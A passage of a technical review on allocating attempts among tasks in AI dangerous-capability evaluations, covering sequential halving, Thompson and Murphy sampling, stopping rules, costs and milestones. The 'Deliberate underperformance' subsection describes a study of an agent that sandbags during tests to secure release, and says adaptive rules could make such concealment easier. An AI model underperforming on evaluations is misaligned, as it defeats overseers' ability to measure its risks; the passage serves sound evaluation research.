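Sequential halving loses the entire advantage in the running example, where it selects the right task at most 78% of the time, because an evaluator has nothing to adapt to until the model succeeds at something. A task with a 20% success rate needs 14 attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success. Giving every task 14 attempts uses 280 of the 400, which leaves 120 to allocate adaptively.

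Hwang and Park (2026), in *Box Thirding*, studied even tighter budgets. They point out that a search can miss the best option either by never testing it seriously or by testing it and misjudging the results. Their method compares three options at a time, tests the best one further, sets the middle one aside for a later comparison and discards the worst. They tried it on 5,513 captions from a *New Yorker* cartoon contest with a budget of 10,000 ratings, or fewer than two per caption on average.

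When the simulated ratings had no noise, equal sampling did best because it covered the most captions. As the noise increased, equal sampling did much worse because it collected so few ratings per caption, while the new method performed well at every noise level. Successes and failures on a task with a 20% success rate are very noisy. An evaluator with only enough attempts for two per task would learn almost nothing about each task by trying them all, but would have to choose nearly at random to concentrate on a few.

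Hwang and Park's analysis also supports spending more of the budget in the early rounds of sequential halving. The standard version doubles the attempts per surviving task each round, so every round uses the same total number of attempts. Their analysis favours a multiplier of about 1.73, which makes the first rounds longer and the last ones shorter. In simulations with 128 options and an average of seven samples per option, the selected option fell short of the best by 0.045 on average with a multiplier of 1.7 and by 0.052 with a multiplier of 2. The gain is small, but it supports lengthening the first round, as suggested earlier for rare successes.

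The savings also depend on the length of the list. *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization* (2015), a paper on choosing settings for training machine-learning models, gives a case in which halving needs a budget of at most 8K⌈log₂K⌉ units for K options, while equal allocation needs at least 2K². For 20 options, both formulas give 800. For 100 options, halving needs at most 5,600 units and equal allocation at least 20,000. The comparison illustrates why a method that saves a lot on hundreds of options may save nothing on 20, although the options in this case are not random success rates.

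A theoretically optimal method may save few attempts in practice. In *Best-arm Identification Algorithms for Multi-Armed Bandits in the Fixed Confidence Setting*, Jamieson and Nowak simulated several methods on lists of arms, including one list with a single arm at 25% and the rest at zero. One of the methods was exponential-gap elimination, which Karnin and colleagues introduced alongside sequential halving. The number of samples it needs grows at the best possible rate, apart from constant factors, but those factors are so large that it barely beat equal allocation with a good stopping rule. A version of LUCB with tighter confidence intervals did best overall.

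### A better choice or a better estimate

Adaptive allocation can improve the chance of selecting the right task and give a more precise estimate of that task's success rate, but an evaluator may get only one of these benefits.

The standard error of an observed rate after n attempts is √(p(1 − p)/n). For the running example's most capable task, equal allocation gives 20 attempts and a standard error of 8.9 percentage points. If the task survives every round of sequential halving, it gets 94 attempts and the standard error falls to 4.1 points. Giving all 20 tasks 94 attempts each would take 1,880 attempts, so sequential halving reaches that precision on the surviving task with almost 80% fewer attempts.

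The extra precision makes it easier to show that a task's success rate is above 10%. With 94 attempts, 15 successes are enough to put the one-sided 95% lower bound above 10%. A task with a true rate of 20% has an 87% chance of getting at least 15 successes. With 20 attempts, the chance of putting the bound above 10% was 37%, as calculated earlier. Both figures assume that the evaluator chose the task before seeing any results.

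Lengthening the first round to ten attempts per task, as suggested earlier, raises the standard error for a finalist with a 20% success rate only slightly, to 4.9 percentage points. It also makes the evaluator much less likely to drop the most capable task early.

### A replay study of an airline agent

The most direct evidence from AI evaluation concerns a different goal, finding an agent's most serious failures with a limited number of trials. *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* (Maji and Ghose Chowdhury, 2026) tested ways of doing this on 70 airline customer-service scenarios from τ-bench, in which an agent uses tools to serve a simulated customer. OpenAI's GPT-4o played both the agent and the customer. There were 824 trials, between 6 and 17 per scenario, and 24 scenarios never produced a failure.

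They then replayed these trials instead of running new ones. When a policy chose a scenario, it received the next recorded outcome from a shuffled list, without replacement. They repeated this with 30 different shuffles, using the same 30 for every policy.

Each scenario had a severity score fixed in advance, from 1 for a failed lookup to 5 for a failure involving an irreversible action. A policy's score was the total severity of the failures it found. The main policy, a form of Thompson sampling, drew a random failure rate for each scenario, multiplied it by the scenario's severity, and chose the scenario with the highest result. Its contextual version also used 17 features known before testing, such as whether the scenario involved a payment, to predict which untried scenarios were likely to fail. The other adaptive policies chose a scenario at random 10% of the time and otherwise repeated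 the one with the highest observed failure rate, or the highest rate multiplied by severity.

The table gives each policy's score as a share of the score of an oracle, which knew every recorded outcome:

| Policy | 50 trials | 100 trials | 300 trials | 700 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal allocation | 24.9% | 26.4% | 37.0% | 81.2% |
| Highest failure rate | 66.5% | 76.0% | 70.4% | 99.9% |
| Highest failure rate × severity | 82.1% | 81.3% | 82.5% | 99.9% |
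| Thompson sampling | 81.8% | 77.7% | 90.3% | 99.7% |
| Contextual Thompson sampling | 86.1% | 79.7% | 90.1% | 99.7% |

With 50 trials, contextual Thompson sampling found 3.5 times as much weighted failure as equal allocation. It used 2.8% of its trials on scenarios that never failed, compared with 34.2% for equal allocation. The contextual features helped only with budgets of 50 and 100 trials. With 300 and 500 trials, Thompson sampling clearly outperformed the simpler severity-based policy because of how it explores. Its advantage over equal allocation shrank as the budget approached the full 824 trials, because every policy then had to use most of the recorded outcomes.

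Part of the 3.5-fold gain came from knowing the severity scores in advance. The study's cost figures imply that about 44 of the 50 contextual trials ended in failure, compared with about 22 of the 50 equal-allocation trials. Adaptive testing therefore found about twice as many failures, and they were on average 1.7 times as severe. An evaluator looking for the highest success rate has no severity scores to use, so would not get that part of the gain.

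Adaptive allocation did very well with a budget of 50 trials, which was too small for equal allocation to try every scenario even once. This was possible because about 42% of trials produced a failure, so there were soon enough failures to guide the allocation. In the running example, the evaluator is looking for successes, and the average success rate is 2.75%, so the evaluator would see only one or two in the first 50 attempts.

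The objective also makes the result hard to transfer. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury rewarded every failure found, so their problem resembles the gambler's problem. A policy could score well by repeatedly running several unreliable scenarios without establishing which failed most often. Each scenario also had at most 17 recorded runs, so a policy that used them all had to switch to another scenario. In a live test, a policy could keep collecting failures from one scenario indefinitely.

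### Stopping when an average is precise enough

The largest published savings come from optstop, a tool that determines when to stop testing rather than searching for a maximum. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes the tool, which the AI Security Institute (AISI) developed for its own evaluation software. The evaluator chooses a target precision, and optstop ends testing when the credible interval (the range that probably contains the true value, given the data and a prior) is narrow enough. It can also end testing when the interval has almost stopped shrinking. Both rules apply to repetitions of a single item and to a whole group of items.

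Pilditch tried optstop in nine settings, covering three types of scoring at low, medium and high performance. Nearly all the settings had 200 items with ten repetitions each, or 2,000 planned trials. All the trials were run, and optstop recorded when it would have stopped, so its estimate could be compared with the full result. When the target was a 97% interval at most five points wide, optstop would have saved between 57% and 97% of the trials. Its estimates differed from the full results by an average of 0.6 percentage points.

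These percentages depend on how many trials the evaluator originally planned. For success-or-failure scoring, the savings were 59% to 84%, so optstop needed roughly 320 to 820 trials. An evaluator who had planned only 400 would have saved about a fifth at best and nothing in the slowest cases. AISI's *Optimal stopping* also says that savings may be lower in designs with fewer trials.

The tool has a safeguard for rare successes. When estimated performance is below 1%, it multiplies the interval's width by five, so testing continues longer. The main experiment never triggered this rule because even the weakest setting had a success rate of about 5%. Pilditch tested the rule separately.

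The safeguard might not protect an evaluator looking for the most capable task. In the running example, the group's average success rate is 2.75%, which is above the 1% cutoff. If all attempts are treated as draws from one pool, the interval for this average becomes narrower than five points after roughly 200 attempts. By then each task has had about ten attempts, and the evaluator can expect only two successes on the most capable task. The average would be precise enough for the evaluator to stop, but the highest success rate would still be very uncertain.

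### Sending attempts to the hardest problems

*Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) moves attempts in the opposite direction, for a different purpose. It aims to predict pass@k, the average probability that a model solves a problem at least once in k attempts, for values of k too large to test directly. Its method repeatedly chooses the problem that looks hardest from the results so far, and gives priority to problems with few attempts.

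This makes sense for large k because a model will almost certainly solve an easy problem within k attempts, whether it succeeds 25% or 75% of the time. The uncertainty comes from the problems it rarely solves. For a simplified estimator, Kazdan and colleagues show that the ideal number of attempts at a problem with success rate p is proportional to √(p(1 − p)^(2k − 1)). With k = 10, this formula would give the fewest of the running example's 400 attempts to the most capable task, which best-arm identification tests most. That task would get about 11 attempts, each 5% task about 28 and each 1% task about 18.

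On simulated data, the method did much better than equal allocation when there were a few very hard problems among many easy ones. On real data, it was difficult to separate the benefit of choosing the problems from the benefit of the improved statistical model.

The closest use of best-arm identification itself is Zouhar and colleagues' work on ranking translation models. In simulations based on a large translation benchmark, adaptive allocation ranked the top models more accurately than equal allocation. They also proved that, when all scores are equally noisy, equal sampling is optimal if mistakes at every position in the ranking matter equally, so the advantage of adaptive allocation comes from giving more weight to mistakes near the top.

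None of these experiments used dangerous-capability tasks. An evaluator could test the methods by replaying stored results, as Maji and Ghose Chowdhury did, instead of running new attempts. A record with 75 attempts per challenge, the number Google DeepMind reported for Gemini 3 Pro, would be large enough to compare equal allocation with several adaptive rules at smaller budgets, if the model succeeded at some challenges.

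## Unequal costs, related tasks and changing success rates

The allocation rules above assume that every attempt costs the same, that results on one task don't help predict results on another, and that success rates stay fixed during the test. Capability tests often violate these assumptions, and each violation requires a different change to the rules.

### Attempts with different prices

An attempt at a simulated network attack can cost ten times as much as one at a short puzzle. An evaluator with a fixed sum of money should therefore attempt the cheaper task more often. *Cost Aware Best Arm Identification* (Kanarios, Zhang and Ying, 2024) derives the lowest possible cost of telling two equally noisy tasks apart. To reach it, the evaluator must attempt each task in proportion to 1/√c, where c is the price of one attempt at that task. With a tenfold difference in price, the cheaper task gets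 about three times as many attempts, and the comparison costs about 21% less than it would with equal numbers of attempts.

A low cost is a reason to test a task more only if its result is still in doubt. In one of the paper's examples, three arms have average rewards of 1.5, 1 and 0.5, and costs of 1, 0.1 and 0.01. Ordinary Track-and-Stop divides the attempts 46%, 46% and 8%, while the cost-aware version divides them 23%, 72% and 5%. The cheapest arm gets the fewest attempts because its low average reward makes it easy to rule out.

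The evaluator can also use a Gittins index to decide whether another attempt is worth its cost. *The Gittins Index* (Scully and Terenin, 2025) introduces the idea through an economics problem called Pandora's box. A player faces several closed boxes and knows the price of opening each one and the odds of what it contains. The player may open any number of boxes but keeps the contents of only one.

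Suppose a box costs $5 to open and has a 20% chance of containing $100, and is otherwise empty. A player who already has α dollars in an open box has a 20% chance of gaining 100 − α dollars by opening this one. That is worth the price as long as 0.2 × (100 − α) is at least 5, which means α is at most 75. The box's index is therefore $75, although its average content is $20. The player opens the box with the highest index first, and stops when an open box contains at least as much as the highest index among the unopened boxes.

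An attempt at a task reveals less than opening a box, because the success rate is still uncertain afterwards. *Efficient Cost-Aware LLM Evaluation via Bayesian Bandit Gittins Indices* (Xie, He and Cao, 2026) defines the index for repeated testing as the smallest value of the best alternative at which the evaluator should stop testing an arm. The index is calculated backwards from the last possible attempt and accounts for everything the evaluator might learn from the remaining attempts.

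Suppose two tasks have one attempt left each, the evaluator must make that attempt before naming the task, and each attempt's price is equivalent to one percentage point of success rate. The model has failed all three attempts at the first task and succeeded in 19 of 98 at the second. If every success rate was equally likely at the start, the estimate for both tasks is now 20%. Another attempt at the first task would move its estimate to 33.3% or 16.7%, so its index α solves 0.2 × (33.3 − α) = 1, which gives 28.3%. Another attempt at the second would move its estimate only to 20.8% or 19.8%, and its index is 19%. The evaluator should therefore start with the first task, which has had far fewer attempts. Doubling the price of its attempt would lower its index to 23.3%.

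Xie and colleagues built this index into GittinsEval, a method for selecting the best configuration of a language model (a combination of model, prompt and settings). They tested it by replaying stored answers from four benchmarks. The school mathematics benchmark had 122 configurations and the everyday physics benchmark had 103, with 1,000 questions each. The largest benchmark had 57 subjects and 1,500 configurations per subject. They calculated costs from each model's published prices. GittinsEval often found a configuration almost as good as the best for 1% to 2% of the cost of running every configuration on every question. Its stopping rule usually ended the test at 1% to 10% of that cost.

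These percentages are less impressive when converted into attempts. With 1,000 questions and equal prices, 1% to 2% is an average of 10 to 20 answers per configuration, which is about what equal allocation gives each task in the running example. Xie and colleagues also tuned the weight on cost using the same benchmarks, and the better of their two versions took its prior from the benchmarks' average scores. An evaluator with a new list of tasks would need another source of information for setting the weight and the prior.

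The method would need changes for rare successes too. It assumes every answer has the variance of a task with a 50% success rate, which is about 25 times too high when the true rate is 1%. A beta distribution, as in top-two Thompson sampling, would fit a list of dangerous tasks better, but the index would take longer to calculate.

### Expected cost per success

Prices can also change which task the evaluator should be looking for. An attacker who can retry freely cares less about the success rate than about the total bill. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead*, by a company that tests models on cyber challenges, proposes reporting the expected cost per success, which is the cost of all runs divided by the number of successes. It gives two results for a leading model:

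| Challenge | Success rate | Average cost of a run | Average cost of a successful run | Expected cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit the misuse of a cryptographic scheme | 1.7% | $3.81 | $2.87 | $224 |
| Move through a network and exploit a known flaw | 4.16% | $40.18 | $7.15 | $965 |

The model succeeds more often at the network challenge, but a success at the cryptographic challenge costs less than a quarter as much. An evaluator concerned about cost would look for the task with the most successes per dollar, p_i/c_i, and set the threshold in dollars. Sequential halving works with little change if the evaluator ranks the tasks by successes per dollar spent. In the running example, if an attempt cost $100 at the 20% task and $10 at a 5% task, a success would cost $500 on average at the first and $200 at the second.

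A run of failures also gives a lower bound on the expected cost per success. By the rule of three, if n attempts at c dollars each all fail, the success rate is below about 3/n, so the expected cost per success is above about nc/3, a third of the money spent. Irregular recommends reporting this spending for unsolved challenges, since failure after $10,000 of attempts is far more informative than failure after $2.

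Expected cost is a useful measure for attackers who try many targets and lose little when they fail. Irregular accepts that it is a poor measure when one failed attempt would alert the defenders, because the success rate then matters more. Expected cost also depends on prices, which fall over time, and on the limits the evaluator sets. The network challenge allowed 1,000 steps per run and the cryptographic challenge only 100, which explains part of the difference in cost.

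### Using results on related tasks

If almost every earlier model that could exploit one kind of software flaw could also exploit a second kind, a new model's success with the first is evidence about the second. Researchers capture such patterns with a score matrix, which has a row for each model and a column for each task or question. They describe each model i by a short list of numbers u_i and each question j by a list v_j of the same length, and predict the probability of a correct answer as

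σ(u_i · v_j), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

This is a low-rank factorization, where "low-rank" means that the lists are short. Earlier models' results determine the numbers for the questions. A few results from a new model are then enough to estimate that model's numbers and predict the rest of its row.

These predictions can bias the choice because they assume that a new model's abilities are correlated in the same way as earlier models' abilities. If a model has one unusual strength, the prediction will be too low on the task it does best. An evaluator who treats that prediction as a measured result will give the task few attempts and may never discover the error.

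*Valid Best-Model Identification for LLM Evaluation via Low-Rank Factorization* (Tolochinsky, Tenzer and Romano, 2026) introduces a method called PULSE that corrects for this. Suppose a model answers 50% of a benchmark's questions correctly, but the predictions average 30%. On randomly chosen questions, the actual score is on average 20 points above the prediction, and adding this difference to the predictions gives an estimate centred on 50%. If the correlation between predicted and actual scores is ρ, the ideal weighting reduces the variance to at most 1 − ρ² times that of an estimate without predictions. A correlation of 0.7 would cut it by about half. PULSE gives the predictions less weight when they appear uninformative.

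They tested PULSE on stored scores for about 4,400 models and 21,500 questions. They used the older half of the models to learn about the questions, then searched the newer half for the best model. To reach 95% accuracy, PULSE needed up to 46% fewer answers than the modified UCB rule of Audibert, Bubeck and Munos. A version that treated predictions as real scores was the least accurate at every budget, worse even than using no predictions.

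PULSE selects among models, and its saving doesn't carry over directly to choosing among tasks. Each of its arms contains thousands of questions, and the predictions help because they vary from question to question. Repeated attempts at one dangerous task all have the same prediction, m. If the observed rate is p̂, the correction gives m + (p̂ − m) = p̂, so the prediction cancels out and saves nothing. Predictions could help if each arm were a family of tasks, such as the same type of exploit against many programs.

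For single tasks, predictions are more useful for deciding what to attempt first, as in contextual Thompson sampling, or as a prior for top-two Thompson sampling. Giving every task a minimum number of attempts would limit the damage from a prediction that is much too low.

### Partial credit from milestones

When the model hasn't fully completed any task, evaluators can still use partial progress to decide which tasks should get more attempts. They divide a task into milestones, such as finding a flaw and then writing working code to exploit it, and record how far each attempt gets.

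Breaking ties by partial progress would help in the first round of sequential halving in the running example, where most tasks tie at zero after four attempts. Suppose every task has two equally hard milestones. The model passes each milestone with a probability of about 45% on the most capable task, for an overall success rate of 20%, and with a probability of 10% on a task with a 1% success rate. If the model fails all four attempts at a task, the chance that it reached the first milestone at least once is still 77% for the most capable task, compared with 32% for the 1% task. Using partial progress would therefore keep the most capable task more often than breaking ties at random. It would work less well if some tasks had an easy first milestone and a nearly impossible second one.

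Milestones can also be tested separately, as Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind did in 2024 to estimate success rates too low to measure directly. They started the agent from a prepared state at the beginning of each milestone, ran it ten times, and multiplied the estimated success rates. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues re-examined the results for the "Implement paper" task, which had four milestones. Two early Gemini models failed all ten unguided runs at every milestone. Google DeepMind reported an upper bound of less than one in 2,700 on the chance of completing the whole task, using a 97.5% credible interval. Forty failures at the complete task would give a much higher 97.5% upper confidence bound of 8.8%.

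Almost all of that improvement comes from assuming that the agent must pass every milestone in order and that its chances of passing each one multiply. Højmark and colleagues found later in 2024 that estimates from milestones can understate the success rate on the complete task. One reason is that the agent may reach the goal by another route. If a model completes a task by the expected route 1% of the time and by an unforeseen one 3% of the time, even a perfect milestone estimate gives 1% when the true rate is 4%.

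Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues showed that the same forty failures support very different claims depending on how much progress an agent loses when it fails. They calculated how many attempts at individual milestones an agent could make before its chance of completing the task might exceed 1%, with 97.5% confidence. The limit is 185 attempts if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but only 10 if it keeps its progress. Both figures assume that the agent does no better in real use than it did from the prepared states, and the test can't check that assumption.

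They also worked out how to divide attempts among milestones when the aim is to certify a low risk from failures alone. If progress is saved at checkpoints, hardly any attempts are needed for the stretches between checkpoints that the agent would almost certainly complete within its budget. The rest should be split equally among the milestones in the harder stretches. These results hold in the limit of rare risks, so they are only a guide for small tests.

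### When success rates change during the test

Evaluators often improve the prompt or repair a tool after seeing the model fail. Suppose one task depends on a web browser that has a fault. The model succeeds 2% of the time with the fault and 30% of the time without it. A rival task doesn't need the browser, and its success rate is 10% throughout. The evaluator makes 20 attempts at each task, repairs the browser, and makes 20 more at each:

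| | Browser task | Rival task |
|---|---|---|
| Expected successes before the repair | 0.4 | 2 |
| Expected successes after the repair | 6 | 2 |
| Average observed rate over all 40 attempts | 16% | 10% |

Equal allocation finds the better task but reports about half its current success rate. An elimination method would probably do worse, because the browser task has a 67% chance of no success before the repair. The evaluator could easily drop it and report a maximum of about 10% instead of 30%. The early failures reflect a success rate that no longer applies, so after the repair the evaluator should set them aside and restart the task, even if the method had already eliminated it. Nine new attempts would have a 96% chance of producing at least one success.

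Giving all 20 tasks in the running example nine new attempts each would use 180 of the 400 attempts, so it helps to know which tasks the fault affected. Logs of the failed attempts can show this. According to *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026), tool-use errors account for more than half of the failed tasks in many agent evaluations. It also describes a cyber evaluation in which the AI Security Institute underestimated models because the models sometimes refused to continue. An evaluator who reads a sample of logs before each elimination could catch such problems in time to keep the affected tasks.

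Bandit researchers have studied changing rewards, but *On the Complexity of Best-Arm Identification in Non-Stationary Linear Bandits* (2026) notes that they have done so less for best-arm identification than for the gambler's problem. In *Best Arm Identification for Stochastic Rising Bandits*, Mussi, Montenegro and colleagues (2023) consider arms that improve each time someone plays them, with smaller gains each time. An evaluator who refines a task's prompt while testing it faces a similar situation. One of their methods adapts successive rejects by averaging only the most recent results for each arm. Another extends each arm's recent trend to the end of the budget, so a weak but improving arm stays in contention. They prove that no method is reliable in this setting unless the budget is large enough. They also assume that gains shrink steadily, which excludes a sudden jump like the one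 from the browser repair.

Adaptive allocation loses its advantage if results can change arbitrarily. Abbasi-Yadkori, Bartlett and colleagues (2018), in *Best of both worlds*, prove that choosing arms uniformly at random achieves the best possible worst-case error rate in that setting, apart from constant factors. A method that drops arms early can fail badly, because an arm that does poorly at first may do well after it is dropped. They also prove that no method can always match the best error rates for both stable and arbitrary results. They look for the arm with the highest total over the whole test, whereas a safety evaluator wants the highest success rate under the final conditions. The simplest protection is to settle the prompts and tools in a pilot and keep them fixed during the main test.

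### Running attempts in parallel

Evaluators who run slow attempts in parallel must choose a whole batch before seeing any of its results. *A Batch Sequential Halving Algorithm without Performance Degradation* proves that this need not affect the choice. With K tasks and batches of b attempts, its method selects the same task as ordinary sequential halving if the number of batches is at least

max(4, K/b) × ⌈log₂K⌉.

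For 20 tasks and batches of 20, the minimum is 20 batches, which equals the 400 attempts in the running example. If each attempt took six hours, the test would last five days instead of the 100 needed to run the attempts one at a time. To handle batches that include the end of one round and the start of the next, the method finishes one task's attempts for the round before starting another's, so that some tasks are ready to advance while others are still running.

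Some other rules are harder to adapt to batches. LUCB chooses only two attempts at a time, and a rule that always picks the highest index would fill the whole batch with one task. Top-two Thompson sampling can fill a batch with separate random draws, which spreads the attempts over several tasks.

Parallel runs can also bias the results if the evaluator acts on each one as it arrives. A successful run stops when the model reaches the goal, while a failed run often continues to the limit. In Irregular's network challenge, successful runs cost $7.15 on average, compared with $40.18 for all runs. Early results would therefore contain too many successes, and tasks with short successful runs would appear to have higher success rates than they do. The evaluator can avoid this by waiting for the whole batch to finish.

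### Deliberate underperformance

All these adjustments assume that the model is trying to succeed. *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem* (Dyer, Jarne Ornia et al., 2025) models an agent that wants to act dangerously but knows that its developer will not release it if its total danger score reaches a threshold. In simulations of 50-round tests, the agent's best strategy was to choose less dangerous actions than it preferred, so that it could act freely after release. Such an agent's success rate at a task depends on its score so far and on what it expects to gain from release, so there is no fixed p_i to estimate. An adaptive rule might make concealment easier, because a few deliberate early failures could lead the evaluator to drop the task.

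## Finding a capable task and ruling one out need different allocations

Best-arm identification finds the task that a model does best, but an inability claim depends on whether any task reaches the threshold. Suppose two tasks have success rates of 40% and 41%. An evaluator would need about 50,000 attempts to be 95% sure which rate is higher, but 20 attempts at either task would usually show that its rate is above 10%.

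### Three questions about one list

An evaluator can ask which task the model does best, whether any task reaches the threshold, or exactly which tasks reach it. The last question is what bandit researchers call the thresholding bandit problem, in which every arm must be sorted as above or below a threshold. *Good Arm Identification via Bandit Feedback* (Kano, Honda and colleagues, 2017) proposed the less demanding problem of naming good arms, those with a mean at or above the threshold, one at a time and each as soon as the evidence allows. For a list of dangerous tasks, naming one good arm is enough to refute an inability claim.

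Their method, HDoC, chooses which arm to try next with a UCB rule, as if it were maximizing reward. It labels an arm good when the arm's lower confidence limit reaches the threshold, and drops the arm when its upper limit falls below the threshold. In one simulation, six arms had success rates from 10% to 60% in steps of 10 points, with a threshold of 35% and δ = 5%. HDoC took 202 attempts on average to identify its first good arm. Identifying all three good arms took 5,237 attempts and classifying all six took about 10,000, because the arms at 30% and 40% are close to the threshold. A method designed for classification, which concentrates on arms near the threshold, took 6,891 attempts to identify its first good arm.

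The difference can be greater when all the rates are close to the threshold. In *lil'HDoC*, Tsai, Tsai and Lin (2024) studied arms within one percentage point of the threshold. Their method makes more attempts per arm at the start and uses confidence intervals that narrow faster. In one of their experiments, identifying the first of three good arms took less than 1% of the attempts needed to classify every arm.

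### The fewest attempts that can settle the question

Kaufmann, Koolen and Garivier (2018), in *Sequential Test for the Lowest Mean*, calculated how many attempts it takes to decide whether any arm's mean is below a threshold, as when a factory checks that every machine in a batch is reliable. Swapping successes and failures turns this into a search for a success rate above a threshold, and the formulas stay the same.

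The formulas use the Kullback–Leibler divergence from earlier, d(p, γ), which is the evidence that an average attempt gives against the rate γ when the true rate is p. Suppose a method must give the right answer with probability at least 1 − δ, whatever the success rates are. Its average number of attempts is then at least

d(δ, 1 − δ) / d(p*, γ) if p* is above γ, and

d(δ, 1 − δ) × the sum of 1/d(p_i, γ) over all K tasks if p* is below γ.

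When some task exceeds the threshold, the evaluator's only possible error is to conclude that every task is below it. Attempts at the task the model is best at provide evidence against that conclusion fastest, so the ideal allocation puts all attempts there. When no task exceeds the threshold, the error is to conclude that just one does. Attempts at one task provide no evidence about the others, so the evaluator has to rule out each task separately. The ideal share of attempts for task i is proportional to 1/d(p_i, γ), so the tasks closest to the threshold get the most attempts.

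With δ = 5%, d(δ, 1 − δ) is 2.65. For a threshold of 10% and a task with a 20% success rate, the divergence is 0.0444, so showing that the task exceeds the threshold takes at least 2.65/0.0444, or about 60 attempts. For a task with a 1% rate, the divergence is 0.0713, so ruling it out takes at least 37 attempts. Ruling out 20 such tasks takes at least 740. Each attempt at a 1% task is more informative than an attempt at the 20% task, so ruling out takes more attempts in total only because there are 20 tasks to rule out.

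The same kind of bound exists for the other two questions. The table compares all three for the running example, giving the minimum average number of attempts per task at δ = 5%:

| True success rate | Number of tasks | Which task is best? | Does any task reach 10%? | Which tasks reach 10%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 | 81 | 60 | 60 |
| 5% | 4 | 38 | 0 | 159 |
| 1% | 15 | 17 | 0 | 37 |
| Whole list | 20 | about 480 | about 60 | about 1,250 |

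If another 1% task replaces the 20% task, the inability claim becomes true, and the minimum number of attempts needed to decide whether any task reaches 10% rises from 60 to about 1,230. Each 5% task needs more than four times as many attempts as each 1% task. Equal allocation would have to give every task the 159 attempts that a 5% task requires, or about 3,170 in total, which is 2.6 times the minimum. If all 20 tasks had a 1% rate, equal allocation would already be ideal, and adaptive allocation could save attempts only by stopping early on tasks where the evidence happened to build up quickly.

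Both bounds grow without limit as a success rate approaches the threshold. A single task with a 9% rate would take about 4,600 attempts to rule out. One solution is to use two thresholds, which Jourdan and Réda (2023) describe in their review of earlier work in *An Anytime Algorithm for Good Arm Identification*. The evaluator must answer yes if some rate is above the higher threshold and no if every rate is below the lower one. If the highest rate is between them, either answer is acceptable. A developer might set the thresholds at 10% and 5% and accept some false alarms about tasks with rates between the two.

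### The cost of finding the right task

The zeros in the table are correct only if the evaluator already knows which task to attempt. Kaufmann and colleagues prove that any method that treats all tasks alike at the start must attempt each of them some number of times, even when the ideal allocation puts every attempt on one task. Their formula for that number is informative only for very strict error limits, below about 1 in 16,000 for a list of 20 tasks. In the running example, however, the length of the search is easy to estimate. If the evaluator picks tasks at random, one attempt in 20 goes to the most capable task and one in five of those succeeds, so the first success there comes after 100 attempts on average. Finding the task may therefore take more attempts than the 60 needed to show that its success rate is too high.

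The search takes fewer attempts when several tasks exceed the threshold. If four of the 20 tasks had a 20% rate, the first success on one of them would come after 25 attempts on average. *The True Sample Complexity of Identifying Good Arms* (Katz-Samuels and Jamieson, 2019) proves a general version of this. When m of n arms are good, the number of samples needed to find one of them grows with n/m instead of n, because the search can ignore most of the list. For example, five tasks chosen at random from the 20 would include at least one of the four 72% of the time.

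Katz-Samuels and Jamieson tested the idea on data from a *New Yorker* caption contest in which readers had rated 9,061 captions funny or unfunny. They counted a caption as good if it was within a chosen tolerance of the best. For a wide range of tolerances, their version of LUCB settled on a good caption with several orders of magnitude fewer ratings than the ordinary version. But they distinguish finding a good caption from verifying that it is good, which requires sampling every caption because an unsampled one might be much better. Ordinary LUCB needed several million ratings to verify that its choice was within about 0.32 of the best.

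A fixed threshold makes a capable task much easier to verify, because an evaluator can show that its success rate exceeds 10% without knowing anything about the other tasks. An inability claim requires evidence about every task. If the evaluator tries five of 20 tasks at random and finds no capable one, the other 15 are as uncertain as before.

### Murphy sampling

An evaluator doesn't know in advance whether any task exceeds the threshold, so can't choose between concentrating on one task and covering them all. Kaufmann and colleagues designed a sampling rule that moves to the right allocation in either case. They call it Murphy sampling, after Murphy's law, because it always assumes the worst. For dangerous tasks, the worst is that at least one success rate is above γ. The evaluator starts with a prior distribution for each task's success rate and repeats these steps:

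1. Draw a possible success rate for every task from its current distribution.
2. If none of the draws is above γ, discard the whole set and draw again.
3. Attempt the task with the highest draw.
4. Update that task's distribution with the result.

Without step 2, this would be ordinary Thompson sampling. If some task exceeds the threshold, its draws are soon almost always above γ, so the evaluator rarely discards a set, and Murphy sampling behaves like Thompson sampling and concentrates on the most capable task. If no task exceeds the threshold, the evaluator discards most sets, and the ones it keeps usually contain only one draw above γ. That draw most often comes from the task the evaluator has done least to rule out, so that task gets the next attempt.

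Suppose there are only two tasks, and the model has failed all 10 attempts at the first and all 30 at the second. If every success rate was equally likely at the start, the first task's rate still has a 31% chance of being above 10%, compared with 4% for the second. Murphy sampling would choose the first task 91% of the time, and Thompson sampling 74%.

Kaufmann and colleagues prove that Murphy sampling's shares of attempts approach the ideal shares in both cases. The method doesn't require setting β, as top-two Thompson sampling does, or forcing attempts, as Track-and-Stop does. Discarding sets takes longer as evidence grows that no task is capable, but in their simulations the test ended before this became impractical.

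The simulations used equally noisy arms and tested whether any had a mean below zero. In one, five arms had means from 0.5 to 1, so the correct answer was that none did. Thompson sampling did very badly because it mostly sampled the arm at 0.5, the closest to the threshold, and took far too long to collect enough evidence about the other four. Murphy sampling did about as well as a rule called LCB, which always samples the arm whose confidence interval extends lowest and is optimal in this case.

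When an arm did cross the threshold, LCB did worse than Murphy sampling. In a simulation with ten arms spread evenly from −1 to 1, it needed more samples under every stopping rule that the paper tested. LCB keeps returning to arms that no longer matter. A formula in the paper implies that if one arm out of 20 is a full unit past the threshold and the others are half a unit short of it, LCB needs at least about four times the ideal number of samples when the error limit is very strict.

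Thompson sampling would probably do less badly on a list of dangerous tasks than in the five-arm simulation. It moves attempts away from weak tasks only after the results distinguish them from the leader, and that takes many attempts when the success rates are 1% and 5%. The formula given earlier for reward-collecting rules implies about 240 attempts at each 1% task in a test of 400 attempts. That is far more than the budget allows, so in practice Thompson sampling would spread its attempts widely.

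### When the budget is fixed

The results on Murphy sampling are for tests that continue until the evidence is strong enough. Jourdan and Réda designed a method, APGAI, that also has guarantees when the money runs out at an arbitrary point. After one attempt at each task, the evaluator looks at the highest observed success rate. If it is no higher than γ, the provisional answer is that no task exceeds the threshold, and the next attempt goes to the task with the smallest value of

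√n × (γ − p̂),

where n is the number of attempts at that task and p̂ is its observed rate. This is the task with the weakest evidence of being below the threshold. If some observed rate is above γ, the evaluator instead attempts the task with the largest value of √n × (p̂ − γ), and names it as the provisional answer.

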